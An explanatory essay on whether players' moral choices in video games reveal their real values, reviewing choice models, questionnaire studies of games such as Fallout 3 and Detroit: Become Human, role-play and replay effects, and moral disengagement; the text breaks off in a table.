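# Do moral choices made in games reveal what players actually value?

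## What a game choice would have to show

Many video games contain moral choices, meaning choices between options that the player or the researchers regard as morally better or worse. A player may free a prisoner or sell him to his enemies, and the story continues accordingly. People face similar choices in online worlds, in virtual-reality experiments and on public websites that present moral dilemmas. The software usually records what each player does (telemetry), so researchers can examine far more choices than they could collect by interview. These records are useful to psychologists, and to developers who want AI systems to act in accordance with human values, only if the choices show what players actually value.

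Suppose a player in a fantasy game has beaten a merchant on a forest road and can now rob him or let him go. She lets him go, and the telemetry entry is the same whatever the explanation. She may care about the merchant and think it wrong to rob a helpless man, even in a game. She may expect a game reward for mercy, which can be anything the game gives for a choice, from points and money to a new piece of story. She may be playing an honourable knight, having robbed the same merchant last week as a bandit. She may also be curious how the story goes if he lives, or she may have pressed the wrong button.

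Robbery is just as ambiguous. A player who would never steal from a shop may rob the merchant because no merchant exists and nobody loses anything. Players share an understanding, called the play frame, that what happens in a game is play and does not count as it would outside. The play frame affects how players' values show up in almost everything they do on screen.

### Inferring a value from a choice

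Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop mental states from the theory. In the simplest version, a person who takes X when Y was also on offer reveals that they rank X at least as high as Y. On this reading, the player has revealed that she ranks sparing the merchant at least as high as robbing him, and there is nothing more to learn about her preference between the two.

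Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believed. A person may prefer x and still choose y because he wrongly thinks that x is unavailable. This kind of case arises easily in games, where a player can overlook the option to spare the merchant, or expect him to draw a knife if she spares him. The most important belief, though, is about what is at stake. Two people with the same strong preference against hurting others will behave differently if only one of them thinks that someone can get hurt.

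Not everyone accepts that preferences are states of mind. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes behaviourism as the opposing view that preferences merely re-describe what people do. Some economists hold this view, and some philosophers who do not go that far still grant that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined. A studio can do so if it only wants to predict how many players will rob the next merchant, but anyone using that pattern to draw conclusions about behaviour outside the game cannot. Hausman points out that a person may prefer bread to cereal when there is butter and cereal to bread when there is none. These preferences look stable only if bread with butter available counts as a different option from bread without. By the same reasoning, robbing a game merchant and robbing a living one are different options,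 and a preference about the first implies nothing about the second until someone explains how the player connects them.

### A simple model of the choice

A small model makes that connection explicit. For any two options A and B, here sparing and robbing:

log-odds of A over B = (w × moral difference + reward difference + story or role difference) / randomness

The odds are the probability of sparing divided by the probability of robbing, so a player who spares three merchants in four has odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when both options are equally likely, positive when sparing is more likely and negative when robbing is. Economists use the same form for ordinary decisions. *ResEcon 703*, a set of econometrics lecture notes, applies it to a commuter choosing between the car and the bus, with differences in travel time and cost in place of the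 terms above.

The moral difference, which researchers want to measure, is how much better the player would judge sparing the merchant to be than robbing him if he were a real person. The weight w is how far the player treats the game's characters as if they counted, from 0, where the merchant is only an image on a screen, to 1, where he matters as much as a real man would. The reward difference is what the game gives for sparing him minus what it gives for robbing him, so it is negative when the game rewards robbery more. The story or role difference covers the knight's code of honour and the wish to see a particular ending, so it includes curiosity.

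Randomness covers slips, inattention and passing moods. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* slides show that, in the general case, very large randomness makes every choice between two options a coin flip, while with no randomness the better option is always chosen. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on the 2000 economics award describes two interpretations of this randomness. In the psychological interpretation, people really do choose somewhat unpredictably, while in the economist Daniel McFadden's, each person's choice is determinate and the analyst lacks information. Both are plausible for game records, since a player's finger can slip, but she may also remember an insult from the merchant that the analyst has never looked up.

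In an invented example, two players choose whether to rob a merchant, with no reward or story at stake and randomness set to 1. The first player's moral difference is 4 and the second's is 1, so they disagree considerably about how bad robbery is. If both treat the merchant as a person (w = 1), the first spares him 98% of the time and the second 73%. If both mostly see a picture (w = 0.1), the figures are 60% and 52%. Lowering w leaves their morals unchanged but removes most of the difference between their recorded choices, and at w = 0 there would be no difference.

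It is just as easy to make the reverse error and credit a player with moral concern he doesn't have. Suppose a third player cares nothing for the merchant, but his role as a knight adds a story difference of 1. He also spares the merchant 73% of the time, so his choices look exactly like the second player's at w = 1. It has been formally proved that choices alone, however many, cannot separate the terms. Researchers therefore need something besides the choices. They can remove the reward, assign the role, ask players what they had in mind, or observe the same people in situations where the victim is real and w can hardly be low.

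### Groups and individuals

Choices in a game can match choices in life in two ways. Group-level agreement means that the same share of people choose an option in the game as outside it. Individual prediction means that knowing a person's choice in the game improves a guess about what that person does outside it. Suppose 100 players of each of two games later find a lost wallet containing cash and the owner's address.

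| Choice in the game | Players | Return the wallet | Keep the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1: spared the merchant | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Game 1: robbed the merchant | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Game 2: spared the merchant | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Game 2: robbed the merchant | 60 | 45 | 15 |

In Game 1, 70 of 100 players spare the merchant and 70 of 100 return the wallet, so the two rates match exactly for the group. But a player's game choice doesn't help predict whether that player returns the wallet, because 70% of those who spare the merchant return it and so do 70% of those who rob the merchant. In Game 2, only 40% spare the merchant while 81% return the wallet, so the game makes the group look much worse than it is. Yet the game choice helps somewhat to predict what each player does, since 90% of those who spare the merchant return the wallet, compared with 75% of those who rob the merchant.

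The usual measure of such a link is the odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. In Game 2, the odds of returning the wallet are 36 to 4, or 9, among the merciful and 45 to 15, or 3, among the robbers, so the odds ratio is 3. In Game 1 it is 1, which means there is no link. The merciful in Game 2 are only 1.2 times as likely as the robbers to return the wallet (90% against 75%), so an odds ratio of 3 does not mean "three times as likely".

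Researchers who use language models to imitate survey respondents face the same division. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, treat matching individual answers and matching the overall distribution as targets that need separate validation. This is because, as *BehaviorBench* (2026) explains, a group measure compares only the overall shares, whereas an individual measure requires a correct prediction for each person.

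A group share also doesn't show how individual players behave. If 75% of players spare the merchant, three quarters of them may always spare and the rest always rob, so that one choice perfectly predicts a player's next. Every player may instead spare the merchant three times in four, and then one choice predicts nothing about how that player differs from the others. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise (2026)* therefore uses a model of group behaviour in which people vary both in their preferences and in how noisy their decisions are.

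Even a close match can be luck. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls that before BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, opened, his team predicted it would carry 6.3% of work trips. In 1975 it carried 6.2%. He says they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. Errors can cancel out in games too. Knowing that it's a game makes robbery easier, while a heroic role makes mercy more attractive, and together these effects may reproduce the share of people who are honest in real life. The match would then break down if the studio cast the player as a villain.

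### What counts as a real-world test

External validity is how far a result found in one setting holds in another. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides the problem into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts, and a game can differ from life on all four. Players are not a representative sample of people, and a player who robs a merchant in a game faces a scripted character, presses a button instead of taking real goods, and is playing rather than going about everyday life.

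Data from ten million more players of the same game would give a more precise estimate of the share who spare the merchant, but would not show how the play frame affects that share. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, note that more observations at one experimental site make that site's result more precise but add no comparison between sites. Their framework also shows that a single comparison between settings that differ in two respects gives only the joint effect. Comparing a game that has a play frame and a reward with a street that has neither therefore cannot show which of the two made the difference.

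The most direct test of values is a consequential choice, one that the chooser believes will really harm or benefit someone. A participant who wrongly believes the victim is real is therefore still making a consequential choice, while one who suspects that the experimenter will step in is making something close to a hypothetical choice, a choice about an imagined situation with no effect on anyone. The game choice and the consequential choice should also involve a similar conflict, as the merchant and the wallet do, where the chooser's gain is someone else's loss. Testing whether game choices predict what individuals do requires the same people in both settings, but testing for group-level agreement can use two comparable samples.

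Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, concede that researchers seldom have a benchmark of people's true preferences. They propose comparing settings that differ in realism, with a more realistic benchmark giving a more rigorous test. A laboratory choice over small sums of real money is therefore a useful benchmark, but a less rigorous one than observing people who do not know they are being studied.

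Haghani and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of support for a measure. Convergent validity is agreement with another method of measuring the same thing, and criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard that researchers have reason to trust. A match between game choices and a morality questionnaire is normally of the convergent kind, and it is weaker evidence because neither measure requires a real sacrifice. Someone who likes to think of herself as kind can tick the kind answer and spare a merchant in a game, but still keep a lost wallet.

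*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* points out that questionnaires have the advantage of capturing a person's general tendency, while a behavioural task captures a single performance. What someone does with a single wallet is also one performance. If one game choice fails to predict one real choice, the cause may be randomness in either choice, so a fair test of individual prediction needs several choices in each setting. It also needs scenes in which players choose differently, because if 97 of 100 players spare the merchant, the scene can hardly show who among them is more honest.

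### The trolley dilemmas

Much research on moral choice uses sacrificial dilemmas, which are starker than the scene with the merchant on the road. In these, a person either lets several people come to harm or harms fewer people to prevent it. The best known is the trolley problem, which has two standard versions. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

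The utilitarian choice is to leave the fewest people harmed, which means diverting the trolley in the first case and pushing in the second. The deontological choice is to refuse to harm one person to save others, which means leaving the switch alone and not pushing. The labels come from two ethical theories, one concerned with outcomes and the other with duties and rights. Guy Kahane, replying to Conway in an online symposium on moral dilemmas, recalls that Philippa Foot, who introduced the switch case, found it obvious that one should divert the trolley, while Judith Jarvis Thomson, who added the footbridge, thought it clearly wrong to push. The original puzzle was to find a principle that explains both verdicts, not to set the two theories against each other. A person who diverts the trolley but will not push has given one utilitarian and one deontological answer, but is not necessarily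 confused.

The labels describe answers rather than the people who give them. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, compares the dilemmas to choosing between a house and an apartment. Buyers weigh size, cost, location and taste, and nobody supposes that those who end up in apartments follow a principle of "apartmentness". Similarly, one person may push the man off the bridge because five lives outweigh one, and another because harming a stranger does not much bother him. Conway describes telling them apart by including dilemmas where the harm does not bring about the better outcome. Someone who cares about outcomes will refuse to do the harm in these dilemmas, while someone untroubled by it may still do it. In a digital version, the player may also push because the man is only a drawing, which would be a low w.

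## Whether players' own morals guide their choices in story games

If players bring their own morals into a game, players with different morals should make different choices. Psychologists have tested this mainly by giving players a questionnaire about right and wrong and comparing their answers with their choices in a story game, where the plot depends partly on what the player does.

There are reasons to expect players' own morals to guide their choices in story games. *Players' Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds* (Melzer and Holl, 2020) notes that people respond socially to on-screen characters even when social cues are minimal, and that they often base moral decisions on such automatic responses. A player who sees a character crying may want to help before remembering that the character isn't real. The communication researcher Ron Tamborini built a model of media use around these moral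 intuitions. It predicts that players with a strong sense of fairness will dislike cheating in a game and cheat less than players who care little about fairness. The prediction holds only if players give more than slight weight to the game's characters.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Most of the studies use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek. It is based on moral foundations theory, according to which people judge right and wrong mainly by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Melzer and Holl describe five sets of intuitions, or foundations. Care concerns suffering and compassion, and fairness concerns justice and honesty. Loyalty concerns obligations to one's own group, authority concerns respect for rank, and purity concerns disgust at things like contamination. Some researchers later added liberty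 as a sixth.

The standard questionnaire has 32 items, six for each of the five foundations and two that check whether respondents are paying attention. In one part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, and in the other they rate how much they agree with moral statements. Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney (2019), in *(A)morally Demanding Game?*, used liberty items in the same format, including the consideration of whether someone was controlled by another person and the statement that people have the right to disagree with those in power. Each respondent gets a score for every foundation, and researchers call the highest-scoring one the most "salient", meaning that it matters most to that person.

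These scores describe what people consider morally important. Melzer and Holl caution that the theory covers only moral judgments and supports only indirect assumptions about behaviour. The scores are also imprecise. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of items captures one thing, with 1 as the maximum and 0.6 as a common minimum standard. *Elderly people and morality in virtual worlds* (Dogruel, Joeckel and Bowman, 2012) reported an alpha of 0.55 for care and 0.82 for purity among older Americans. Random error in a score reduces its correlation with anything else to roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of alpha. With an alpha of 0.55, a true correlation of 0.40 between care and some perfectly measured behaviour would appear as about 0.30. A weak correlation between scores and choices may therefore be due to measurement error in the questionnaire.

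### Fallout 3

The study that other researchers most often cite for a link between players' morals and their choices is *Mirrored morality* (Weaver and Lewis, 2012). Weaver and Lewis had 75 people fill out the questionnaire and then play the first full act of Fallout 3, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. They recorded the play and coded the moral decisions. In one scene, described in The Conversation's *Videogames and morality*, another child tries to bully the player's character into handing over a sweetroll the character received at a tenth birthday party. The player can surrender the sweetroll, fight the bully or insult his mother, among other responses.

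Most players made moral decisions and treated the characters as if they were real people. Players' questionnaire scores also predicted differences in their choices. This is stronger evidence that their own morals guided them than the fact that most chose morally, because it concerns individuals. Players who behaved antisocially felt more guilt but enjoyed the game no less. Their guilt suggests that the characters mattered to them, and their enjoyment suggests that the guilt did not spoil the game enough to deter them from doing the same again.

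With 75 players, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant. Studies this small miss weaker correlations and tend to overstate the ones they detect, so the study needed to be repeated with more people.

The Conversation raises two further problems. Weaver and Lewis disguised the purpose of their questionnaire so that players would not be thinking about morality, but the first act of Fallout 3 also contains a questionnaire, with plainly moral questions. The act also teaches the controls, so newcomers may not have known that they could behave badly, or may not have wanted to disrupt the lesson. Such caution could explain why most players behaved well. It explains less well why the scores predicted which players behaved better, because caution alone would make players more alike. The in-game questionnaire is the more serious problem, since it could have reminded players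 of the answers they had just given and so strengthened the match between those answers and their choices in the game.

According to Popular Science's *Want to Dominate The Game?* (2012), Weaver stresses that people who make immoral decisions in games don't do so because they are evil. The article adds that players who know a moral-choice game well may start playing simply to win. If so, a link between morals and choices found in players' first hours of a game could fade by the time they finish it.

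Marina Krcmar and Drew Cingel (2016) used the same game but asked players to think aloud, which gives some insight into why they made their choices. Melzer and Holl report that 54% of the players' considerations were moral and 46% were strategic. Helping a city because it felt like home counted as moral, while helping a character in order to earn in-game currency counted as strategic. Telemetry would record both simply as helping. Harmful acts are no easier to interpret. *Understanding the Impact of In-Game Choices on the Experience of Appreciation* (Iten, 2018) quotes one of these players, who killed a character called the overseer mainly because he was beating his daughter. A researcher who codes every killing as immoral would count this against the player, although the player may have acted out of the same concern for the vulnerable that the care scale measures.

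### Testing each foundation separately

In a more controlled study, *Gut or Game?* (2012), Sven Joeckel, Nicholas Bowman and Leyla Dogruel gave players six scenarios, one for each of the five moral foundations and one neutral. They expected players to respect the foundations that mattered most to them and to violate the others more or less at random. According to kksgandhi's reading notes, *Moral Intuitions And Video Game Decisions*, the first prediction held, with players less likely to violate the foundations that were more salient to them.

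The same three researchers ran a companion study with 116 older people in Germany and the United States, with an average age of about 67. Dogruel and her co-authors expected people with settled morals and little gaming experience to rely on the values they use outside games. In a medieval-style world built with the tools of the game Neverwinter Nights, participants visited six characters. Each character described a situation, and the participant told him whether to commit a moral violation. In the scene that matched the moral foundation they scored highest on, 16% of participants chose the violation, compared with 56% in the scene that matched their lowest.

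Much of the gap could come from differences between the scenes, so it may be weaker evidence of individual prediction than it appears. Care and fairness had the highest average scores in both countries, and their scenes also drew the fewest violations. If everyone ranked one of these two highest and one of the other three lowest, and personal scores had no influence on choices, the violation rates would equal the averages for the two sets of scenes. Those averages are close to the rates Dogruel and colleagues observed.

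| Share choosing the violation | Germans | Americans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the care and fairness scenes | 17% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Scene matching the person's highest foundation | 23% | 10% | 16% |
| Average of the loyalty, authority and purity scenes | 68% | 37% | 51% |
| Scene matching the person's lowest foundation | 75% | 40% | 56% |

The calculation is rough, because not everyone ranked the foundations that way, but it shows that a gap of 40 percentage points can arise even when people's own scores barely predict their choices. Participants also filled out the morality questionnaire after playing, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done.

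A fairer test compares people who score high and low on a foundation within the same scene. Tamborini and six colleagues (2018) came closer to this with 186 participants, who filled out the questionnaire and then played a quest for each foundation and a neutral one. According to Tampere University's *Moral Judgements in Play*, participants' baseline morals predicted their choices better than the intuitions the game had just brought to mind. But fairness scores did not predict who would steal from children, and purity scores did not predict who would swim in vile water. Even players with low scores avoided both. Tamborini and colleagues suggest that these players feared punishment in the game or harm from the swim. Stealing from children may also be so widely condemned that people who care little about fairness in general still refuse to do it.

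Other work suggests a link but measures it less directly. Melzer and Holl cite a 2015 case study of the science-fiction series Mass Effect, in which Boyan, Grizzard and Bowman asked whether moral intuitions influence who plays as a hero and who as an antihero. Melzer and Holl take the study as evidence that players typically follow their moral principles. They also report an experiment by Krcmar and Allison Eden (2017) using a mission in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in which players had to shoot innocent civilians. Players for whom care was highly salient felt guiltier. They clearly brought their morals into the game, but because everyone had to shoot, telemetry would not show who felt guilty.

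### A game built for research

Commercial games surround moral choices with rewards and plot, so Hodge and colleagues used a game they had built for research. It has little story and six scenes in separate rooms, one for each moral foundation, including liberty. In the care scene, an injured person sits crying after heavy books have fallen, and the player can help the person or drop more books on them. The researchers tested 115 students and analyzed data from 101.

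On average, players chose the prosocial option in 5.2 of the six scenes. Their choice in a scene had no statistically significant association with whether the matching moral foundation was among their most or least important. Hodge and colleagues conclude that, overall, real-life morality was unrelated to decisions in the game.

The result is less contradictory than it seems, because nearly all players chose the same way in most of the scenes, which therefore could not have revealed a link. Of the 101 players, only four hurt the injured person, four sabotaged the stage for free expression and two chose the unfair option. Only two scenes divided the players much. About a third broke a secret promise, and about a third damaged a general's boots after he had ordered them to sort the boots out. A link would have been easier to detect in these two scenes, but the questionnaire still did not significantly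 predict the choices (p = 0.44 for loyalty and 0.12 for authority, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). However, a player who damaged the boots may respect authority and simply have found the option funny.

Hodge and colleagues also combined the six choices into one score, from −6 for a player who always chose the antisocial option to +6 for one who never did. Players who scored one point higher on care, which the questionnaire measures from 0 to 5, had choice scores 0.82 higher on average. Changing one choice moves the choice score by 2, so this difference is about four-tenths of a choice. The test for care gave p = 0.010, but the researchers tested six foundations, and a standard correction for multiple tests would require p below 0.008. Together the six foundations explained 11% of the variation in choices, or about 5% after an adjustment for the number of predictors.

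Gaming history explained far more, 37% before the adjustment and 30% after it. Players who said they usually played evil characters made about one more antisocial choice out of six than other players with otherwise equal gaming histories. Someone's style of play may therefore be fairly stable from game to game but have little to do with their views about right and wrong. An analyst who saw this consistency in telemetry could easily mistake it for a moral trait.

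### Detroit: Become Human

The 2018 game Detroit: Become Human, in which the player controls three androids during an android uprising, provides much larger records through its worldwide statistics on players' choices. Holl and Melzer (2021), in *Moral Minds in Gaming*, coded these statistics and classed 73.21% of the decisions written into the game as morally relevant, most often because they involved harm or authority. Players tended to choose the moral options, and did so more often when a timer was running and when nonhuman characters were involved.

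The second finding may have arisen because the story is told from the androids' side, rather than because people care more about androids than about humans. The player is an android and the plot concerns the androids' oppression, so the role encourages sympathy for them.

The worldwide statistics give only group shares, so Holl, Melzer and Georges Steffgen followed up with a laboratory experiment on individual players. In *To Kill or Not to Kill* (Holl, Steffgen and Melzer, 2022), 101 participants played four chapters for about 55 minutes and faced between eight and 13 moral decisions, depending on their path through the story. Before playing, some read a description of their character as morally engaged, others read one of him as morally disengaged, and a control group of 20 read nothing. The researchers had also measured traits such as empathy.

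Holl and Melzer's results poster reports that about 69% of choices were moral. The share was 69.9% among players given the moral character, 69.7% among those given the immoral one and 67.5% in the control group, differences well within chance. Holl and Melzer conclude that reading a text before play failed to change decisions, which is a more modest claim than saying players ignored the role and followed their own consciences. A page of description is a weak way to assign a role when the next hour of story presents the character differently.

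Players chose the moral option 72.1% of the time under time pressure and 65.5% without it, an odds ratio of about 1.4. *Kill or Spare*, a conference version of the study, reports the same overall result. The timed and untimed decisions came from different points in the game's script, which is why Holl and Melzer call this part of the design quasi-experimental. The timed scenes may just have had more appealing moral options, so the result doesn't establish that people are good by instinct and become calculating when they have time to think. In the five decisions without a timer, quick and slow players differed significantly in only two.

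Wright and Denisova (2024), in *It's a Terrible Choice to Make but Also a Necessary One*, cite the two Detroit studies as showing that players largely keep to their moral codes under time pressure. The choice data don't establish this, because the Detroit researchers decided which options were moral, and a player who picked one may not have been following her own moral code. The experiment also measured players' traits, which could have linked their choices to their own morals. But Holl (2022) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Moral Decision-Making in Video Games*, that the results were inconclusive for both empathy and moral disengagement, the habit of excusing one's own wrongdoing.

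Wright and Denisova cite an interview study of Detroit players by Arrambide and colleagues (2022) as one of several studies suggesting that people often use their own morals in games, though they add that the relationship between in-game and real-life morality is still debated. Interviews can uncover reasons that telemetry misses, but players may explain their choices in ways that make them look principled, and interviewers have little means of checking those explanations.

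### What a good majority leaves open

Studios have released figures consistent with the research. About 10% of players reportedly played evil characters in the fantasy game Fable, and about two-thirds of Mass Effect 3 players took the considerate "Paragon" path, while one-third took the ruthless "Renegade" path. These figures are company statements, not research data, and it is unclear how cruel a player had to be to count as evil. Even a Renegade is a hero trying to save the galaxy. Lange (2014) surveyed more than 1,000 gamers for *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* and found a similar preference for good, although players were more likely to choose evil on a second playthrough.

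A majority like this is easy to produce, because players need only lean slightly towards the option the story makes more attractive. Melzer and Holl give an example from the first Mass Effect, where the player must kill or spare an alien queen who begs for her life. The vast majority spare her, even though they have killed dozens of her people on the way. Their mercy may be sincere, but it depends heavily on a scene in which the fighting stops and the victim speaks.

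The Detroit experiment allows a rough check on how much players differed from one another. The share of moral choices ranged from 22% to 100% between players, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 16 percentage points. This seems to separate the kind from the callous. Now suppose that all the players were exactly alike, and that each chose the moral option with a probability of 0.69 every time. Over n decisions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

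√(0.69 × 0.31 / n)

which is 13 points for 13 decisions and 16 points for eight. Most of the observed spread could therefore be luck. The chance figure would be somewhat lower in practice, because some scenes pulled nearly everyone the same way, and that leaves some room for lasting differences between players. To establish them, researchers would have to show that a player's choices in one half of the scenes predict the same player's choices in the other half.

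The scene clearly affected what players chose. Of the 13 decisions, eight had a significant majority for the moral option, two had one for the immoral option, and three had no significant majority. The same players would have looked more moral if the game had included only the eight scenes where the moral option won.

### Comparing play with conduct

Nearly all of this research compares choices in a game with questionnaires, interviews or what players say while playing. Agreement between them is convergent evidence at best. No published study appears to compare people's choices in a commercial story game with how the same people treat others when something real is at stake. Recent work has mostly addressed other questions. Wright and Denisova surveyed 30 players and interviewed 11 about how game mechanics affect their decisions, and Bubnowska's *How decisive are you while playing a video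 game?* (2025) examines how far the choices in Detroit are an illusion.

The study by Hodge and colleagues comes closest to such a test. After the game, participants chose easy or hard tangram puzzles for another person, who would win a prize by completing 11 of them in ten minutes. The other person did not exist, but participants were led to believe they did, so the choice seemed to have real consequences. Those who were more helpful with the puzzles had also been somewhat more prosocial in the game. With empathy, guilt and several other measures held equal, a difference of one standard deviation in helpfulness went with a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in the game score. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061) and is compatible with either no link or a moderate one.

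Even a firm result would have been hard to interpret. Participants gave up nothing by helping the other person, so the task did not set their own gain against someone else's loss, as deciding whether to keep a lost wallet does. They also made both choices in one laboratory session, where a wish to impress the researchers could have led the same people to behave well both times.

The order of the tasks also matters, because playing can change what people do next. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment by Morgan Ellithorpe and others (2015) in which players who saw their gameplay as moral later behaved more antisocially, as if they had earned the right to. This effect could hide a real link between players' morals and their choices. The opposite effect, in which helping in a game puts people in a helpful mood, could create a false one.

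Iten and her colleagues studied these after-effects in several experiments on voluntary choices in games, some of which measured real-life prosocial behaviour. In the first, giving players a choice in an interactive story had no effect on how prosocially they behaved afterwards. In later ones, the effect of choosing to help depended on whether the game rewarded it. These experiments tested whether a choice changes the player, not whether it reveals what the player was like before. Researchers could separate the two by observing how people behave before they play, or long enough afterwards for any mood to have passed.

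## How role-play and knowing it is a game change choices

Players who care about right and wrong can still set their morals aside in a game, because they are playing a villain or because no real person gets hurt. Scholars disagree about how completely play suspends ordinary rules. If it suspends them entirely, an analyst can learn nothing about a player's values from a robbery in a game.

### The magic circle

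The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga wrote in the 1930s that play happens in a space apart from normal life, where different rules hold. *Erasing the magic circle* (Calleja, 2012) quotes a passage in which he sees no formal difference between a space for play, such as a tennis court or a chessboard, and a sacred one, such as a temple or a magic circle. Game scholars later called the boundary around any game the "magic circle". The game designer Eric Zimmerman gives the example of Jane Smith, a 28-year-old gamer who becomes the Level 62 GrandMage Hargatha inside the circle.

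Consalvo (2009), in *There is No Magic Circle*, objects that players bring their ordinary lives into the game. Many of the players she interviewed about cheating felt they had to justify it. One used cheat codes only after finishing a game once on her own, because she wanted to earn her success. Consalvo concludes that the ordinary rules of life apply in games, but "in addition to, in competition with, other rules".

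She recommends replacing the circle with an idea from the sociologist Gary Alan Fine, who studied role-playing gamers in the 1980s. Fine described three frames that players switch between, often within seconds: everyday common sense, the rules of the game, and the fantasy world. A player might rob a merchant because her character is a bandit, or because she thinks the rules leave no other way to get his key. She might then spare the next merchant because her young son has come in to watch.

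If the magic circle completely separated play from ordinary life, the weight w that players give to a game's characters would stay near zero, and players' morals outside the game would not predict their choices in it. On Consalvo's view, w rises and falls during play and competes with other motives, so players' morals should predict their choices, but how well should vary with the scene and the moment. The Fallout 3 study fits her view better, since moral questionnaire scores predicted choices in the game. But almost any weak correlation would fit her view, which makes it hard to refute.

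Players' refusals are also evidence against the idea that games are sealed off from ordinary morals. Lange asked 1,067 gamers whether they had ever met an act in a game so vile that they refused to commit it, and 43% said they had. Many would not kill the Little Sisters, the young girls in the shooter BioShock, or set off the nuclear bomb in Fallout 3. However, 56% had never refused anything, and 31% had never felt guilty about anything they did in a game. The 43% includes anyone who has refused even once in years of play, so it doesn't show how often players refuse on moral grounds.

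The rules of a game can influence players without their noticing. In one scene of the military shooter Spec Ops: The Line, an angry crowd throws rocks at the player's soldier. Firing into the air drives the people away, but the game doesn't point this option out. One of Lange's respondents refused to shoot and struck out at close range instead, which also dispersed the crowd. In 2013, 31.6% of players on the gaming platform Steam had the achievement for crossing the line in this scene, and 22% had the one for holding it. Some who shot at the crowd may have wanted to spare it but assumed, after hours of playing a shooter, that shooting was their only option.

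### Two playthroughs by the same player

Role-play can lead one person to make opposite moral choices in two playthroughs of the same game. About 60% of Lange's respondents said they play games with moral choices more than once, and she asked them about each playthrough.

| Playthrough | Good | Choice by choice, or neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one | 59% | 39% | 5% |
| First of several | 63% | 27% | 9% |
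| Second | 16% | 35% | 49% |

(The first row adds up to slightly more than 100% in Lange's article.) One respondent described playing "once as the lawful good hero, and once as the chaotic evil backstabber". Others replayed to see story content they had missed or to try different abilities. Lange doesn't report how many switched from good to evil. But since 9% of replayers were evil the first time and 49% were evil the second time, at least 40% must have turned evil after a good or mixed first playthrough.

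Suppose 100 of these replayers each complete two playthroughs, and the studio keeps no record of which came first. Of the 200 playthroughs in the telemetry, 79 are good and 58 are evil. An analyst who treats each one as a different player will conclude that 29% of players are evil, about three times the share on the first playthrough. If the telemetry shows which playthroughs belong to the same account, the analyst will find many players who were good once and evil once. Many of them follow a definite plan, but the analyst might naturally conclude that they don't care which they are. Lange notes that studios' data don't usually track replays.

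The games journalist John Walker has described playing both as himself and as a villain. In Švelch (2010), *The Good, The Bad, and The Player*, he says that he normally makes the decisions he thinks he would really make, and that his characters end up embarrassingly pure. In 2009 he replayed the Star Wars game Knights of the Old Republic as the vilest character he could manage. When he met a doctor who was secretly treating the poor for free, he threatened to report the doctor unless he handed over all his money and medical supplies. Walker wrote that "it hurt to do it" and that he physically winced.

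Telemetry would record only the extortion. Yet Walker's morals had not changed, and the wince suggests that he still cared somewhat about the doctor. In the model, a large enough story difference can reverse the choice even when w and the moral difference both stay high. A cruel choice is therefore poor evidence that a player has stopped caring about the characters, let alone about real people.

First playthroughs probably reflect a player's morals better than later ones. Among the replayers Lange surveyed, 80% said they always or usually follow their real morality the first time. Of those who play only once, 55% said they usually do what they would do in real life, and 10% said they always do. But these are players' beliefs about themselves, and many people have never faced a choice such as whether to save a friend or a city. Some gamers also regard the good path as the "correct" way to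 play a game first, which is more a gaming convention than a moral conviction.

A second playthrough can differ from the first even when the player has no plan to be evil. In *Repeated play reduces video games' ability to elicit guilt* (2017), participants played versions of the same violent game on four days, some as United Nations soldiers and others as terrorists. On the fifth day, everyone played a new game as a terrorist. Players felt less guilt over the original game as they repeated it, and the decline carried over to the new game. Matthew Grizzard, who led the research, told the University at Buffalo (2016) that the reason was still a mystery. Comparisons of two playthroughs therefore have to account for how long the player has already spent killing characters, as well as for the role.

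Lange's percentages shouldn't be applied to gamers in general. She recruited through Twitter, a Reddit community and a gaming blog, and respondents chose whether to take part; 88% of them were male. Only 1% said they don't finish their games, whereas she cites a 42% completion rate for Mass Effect 3 players. Her sample may therefore greatly overrepresent people who replay games. If only ten players in 100 replayed and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, about 13% of playthroughs would be evil instead of 29%. The size of the distortion depends on the game, and a studio can remove it by recording the order of playthroughs.

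### Excuses for harming characters

Games also make harm easier by giving players excuses for it. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually avoid hurting others because they expect to feel guilty, and that they can switch off this restraint by reinterpreting the act. He called this moral disengagement.

Hartmann's *The "Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames" Model* applies the idea of moral disengagement to games. Hartmann argues that players intuitively respond to characters as if they had minds, even though they know the characters don't. Players therefore feel that characters deserve decent treatment, and they feel guilty about harming one without good reason. Guilt spoils the fun, so games designed to entertain contain cues that make the violence seem acceptable. Bandura's eight forms of disengagement all have counterparts in games.

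| Form of disengagement | Example in a game |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | The player kills to save the world |
| Euphemistic labelling | An officer orders the player to "take out" the enemy |
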